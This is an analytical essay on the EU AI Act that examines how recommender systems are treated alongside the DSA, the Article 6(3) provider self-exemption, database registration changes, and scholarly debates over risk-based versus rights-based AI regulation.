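The Omnibus, the European Union's amending regulation, confirms this division of work. Under recital 32, the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties are the "first point of entry" for assessing AI embedded in the largest platforms. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, but apart from the bans in Article 5, few of the Act's duties apply to the recommender.

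### The Parliament's attempt in 2023

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 would have added to Annex III recommenders that suggest user-generated content on the largest social media platforms, as designated under the DSA. Members cited the platforms' reach and their influence on online safety, public opinion and elections. The platforms would have had to meet the high-risk requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Members expected this to help the platforms meet their DSA duties as well.

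The final Act has no such entry. Under recital 118, AI embedded in the largest platforms is instead subject to the DSA's risk-management framework, and platforms that follow that framework are presumed to fulfil the corresponding duties of the AI Act.

Dropping the entry probably harmed users less than it might seem. Accuracy is a poor measure of a recommender's safety, because software that predicts more accurately what will keep people watching may do more harm. The DSA covers effects on elections, public debate and health, which are closer to what worried the Parliament. High-risk status would have added technical documentation and a conformity assessment before launch, but only for platforms that already had to assess their risks. Neither the Parliament's entry nor the DSA's systemic-risk duties would have covered a smaller platform popular in one country.

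Recommender systems are therefore evidence that the Act does not base its disclosure duties on harm to the public. Its duties for chatbots and generated content depend on whether people might be mistaken about what they are dealing with, regardless of how many people the system affects.

### When a provider exempts its own system

A second gap affects people whose applications are handled by software. For example, a university might use an AI tool to process applications for its master's degrees. Admission to education is on the Annex III list, but the tool's provider may conclude under Article 6(3) that the tool is not high-risk if one of four conditions applies. The examples below come from the European Commission's draft or follow closely from it.

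| Condition | Can be exempt | Cannot be exempt |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting applications by the level of study applied for | Ranking applications, or labelling documents "useful" and "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Pointing out contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
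| It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Showing a reviewer that a completed decision differs from similar ones | Replacing the completed decision without proper human review |
| It prepares for an assessment | Giving the decision-maker the relevant legal provisions | Recommending what to decide in a particular case |

Adding a human to the process is not enough to exempt a system. A provider also cannot gain the exemption by splitting a ranking tool into small, harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses them together if their combined output materially influences a decision. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt, even if those people are the staff. Software that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions therefore loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

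The Commission considers that a system that meets one of the conditions needs no separate assessment of how much harm it could do, though the draft accepts that "certain risks might remain". For example, the Commission thinks returning incomplete forms to applicants could qualify. If the university's tool did this and wrongly returned a student's complete form on the last day to apply, she may miss out on a place without anyone assessing her application.

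### Registration without an explanation

The provider must still register the exempted tool in the public EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this requirement, but lawmakers kept it in the Omnibus, with a shorter form, because registration remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, according to recital 22 of the regulation.

The provider's entry no longer includes two items that the original annex required: a short summary of why the provider considered its system not to be high-risk, and a list of the member states where the system was available. It still names the provider, the system, its purpose and the condition that the provider relies on. A student organisation could therefore learn that the provider calls its tool "preparatory" but not why. The provider must still write a full assessment for the authorities, so the change saves it little work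 and mainly affects the public.

Once the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the university has any of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The university does not have to tell applicants that it uses the tool, and they cannot demand an explanation under Article 86. Article 50 still applies if the tool chats with them, and data protection law may entitle them to other information.

If the provider has classified the tool correctly, applicants usually lose little, because the tool has no real influence on the decision. A wrong classification could harm them. Market surveillance authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but the applicants, who might have complained, do not know that the tool exists. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy a system, which helps the university more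 than it helps applicants.

### Do the categories follow risk?

The recommender's classification depends on the provider's intention, and the university's exemption depends on the type of task. Neither depends directly on risk as Article 3 defines it, which is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

The legal scholar Martin Ebers considers this a general weakness of the Act. His *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act fail to deliver it. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), he objects that lawmakers fixed the categories in advance and made them inflexible, and that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. The same paper adds that no major AI law has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

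*Deciding how to respond* (2025) cites Novelli and colleagues, who object that the Act focuses on fields of application instead of concrete scenarios. The video platform's recommender, for example, poses different risks when it ranks political clips the night before a vote than when it ranks cooking videos. *Deciding how to respond* also criticises the Act for having no mechanism to weigh an AI system's benefits to society against its risks.

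CCIA (2024), an association of technology companies, promoted Ebers's study and warned lawmakers elsewhere not to adopt the EU's approach without careful consideration. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but a law that followed risk more closely would not necessarily be lighter for them, because it might well cover the largest platforms' recommender systems.

Gasiola and colleagues' reading of the Act answers part of this criticism. They agree that lawmakers set the risk levels from above, but argue that the Act weighs possible harm against a system's purpose and the burden of regulation. For example, emotion recognition at work is generally illegal but allowed for medical and safety reasons. On this view, the Act does take benefits into account, although lawmakers did most of the weighing when they wrote the categories.

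Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the Act puts severity first and considers probability afterwards, rather than simply multiplying the two, because multiplying can rank a trivial harm above a severe one. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harm that scores 1,000 for severity, and another has a 50% chance of causing a harm that scores 1. The expected harm is 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The Act's ban on police use of real-time facial identification in public spaces reflects this severity-first approach, since it applies, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in each case.

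This explains the bans and most of Annex III well, but it works less well for small, frequent harms. If each of the platform's 50 million users watches 100 clips a day, the recommender makes 5 billion choices daily. If only one in a million of them harmed someone's mental health, that would be 5,000 cases a day. Yet for a single clip, both the probability and the severity look low. Gasiola and colleagues recognise this problem, using social media as their example, and recommend estimating risk in several ways so that nobody can rely on the most convenient one.

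### The value of fixed categories

The European Commission defends the closed list in Annex III as targeted and proportionate, because it spares most AI systems in its eight areas unnecessary burdens. Classification also has the same effect in every member state. A developer of admissions software can look up its duties before writing any code, and an authority can enforce them without first proving how likely harm is.

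Fixed categories also leave less room for what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A provider that collects little data about its system will observe few harms, and could claim that their probability is close to zero. That claim would not help it under the Commission's reading of Article 6(3), which bases the exemption on what the system does. The provider could still describe a ranking tool as merely preparatory, but an authority can check that description against the software more easily than it can check an estimate of probability.

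So far the list has given less certainty than this defence suggests. The Commission's draft takes 147 pages to explain Annex III, and EPD says the final version is due by the end of 2026. EPD still welcomes the draft's worked examples as a real improvement in legal certainty.

Certainty also has a drawback when technology changes. In *Risks Without Rights?*, Rangone and Megale warn that rules based on risks identified in advance may become obsolete, and they think this had already happened by 2021, when large language models were spreading. The bans on sexual images support their warning, since lawmakers had to amend the Act to add them less than two years after it entered into force.

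The Commission can add a new use to Annex III's existing areas if it poses at least as much risk as those already listed. One of those areas includes democratic processes, so the Commission could try to add the largest platforms' recommenders. A platform would probably reply that it intends its feed for entertainment, and the dispute would again be about what the system is intended to do.

### Starting from rights

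Some critics reject risk as the starting point. The digital rights organisation Access Now argued in 2021, before the Commission had published its proposal, that the EU should base AI regulation on fundamental rights, which companies must respect however low they estimate the risk to be. Yeung and Bygrave, whom Gasiola and colleagues cite, similarly treat these rights as moral limits on what public and private bodies may do.

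*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) adds that sorting systems into categories involves subjective judgements, which can reflect and perpetuate existing power structures. In the student's case, the provider decides that its tool is harmless, and she has no say in that decision and gets no notice of it. A right to know about software that handles her application would not depend on the provider's opinion.

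Gasiola and colleagues reply that protecting rights and measuring risk are compatible. Courts already compare how seriously different measures interfere with rights, and they sometimes value the harm in money, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay someone €400 for unlawfully transferring personal data to a third country. Even where money is not a suitable measure, a court or regulator can rank one interference as worse than another. Unless the same rules apply to every system, someone has to decide which systems need more attention.

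Rights also depend on people being able to enforce them. CK, the Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract, had to spend years in court to enforce her right to an explanation, whereas testing before launch also protects people who would never sue.

The reply is convincing for conformity assessments, which are expensive and which authorities have limited capacity to check. It is weaker for notices, because the university could tell applicants about its tool in one sentence of a confirmation email, at almost no cost. It need not mention software that only removes duplicate files, but a tool that can send back an application on deadline day seems important enough to mention, whatever its legal category. EU law already grants some rights without estimating the risk to each person. For example, every user of the largest platforms can choose a feed without profiling, whether or not the normal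 feed has harmed them.

### Transparency risk as a level or a kind

*Bounding the Black Box* lists "limited/transparency risk" as one of four tiers, between high and minimal risk. Gasiola and colleagues count three, leaving this one out because legal scholars, including Gasiola in earlier work, have argued that it is not a distinct level.

The job-interview chatbot is evidence for the second view. It is high-risk and also subject to duties under Article 50, but a system cannot be at two levels of the same scale. Transparency risk makes more sense as a kind of risk, which a system can pose whatever its level.

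The four-tier picture treats transparency risk as a level of risk, which puts the video platform's recommender in the bottom tier with the spam filter. Lawmakers did not find the recommender harmless, and in the DSA they treated the design of recommenders as a possible source of systemic risk. The recommender poses little transparency risk because viewers know that software chooses their clips. Its possible effect on an election is a different kind of risk, which the AI Act covers only when someone intends it.
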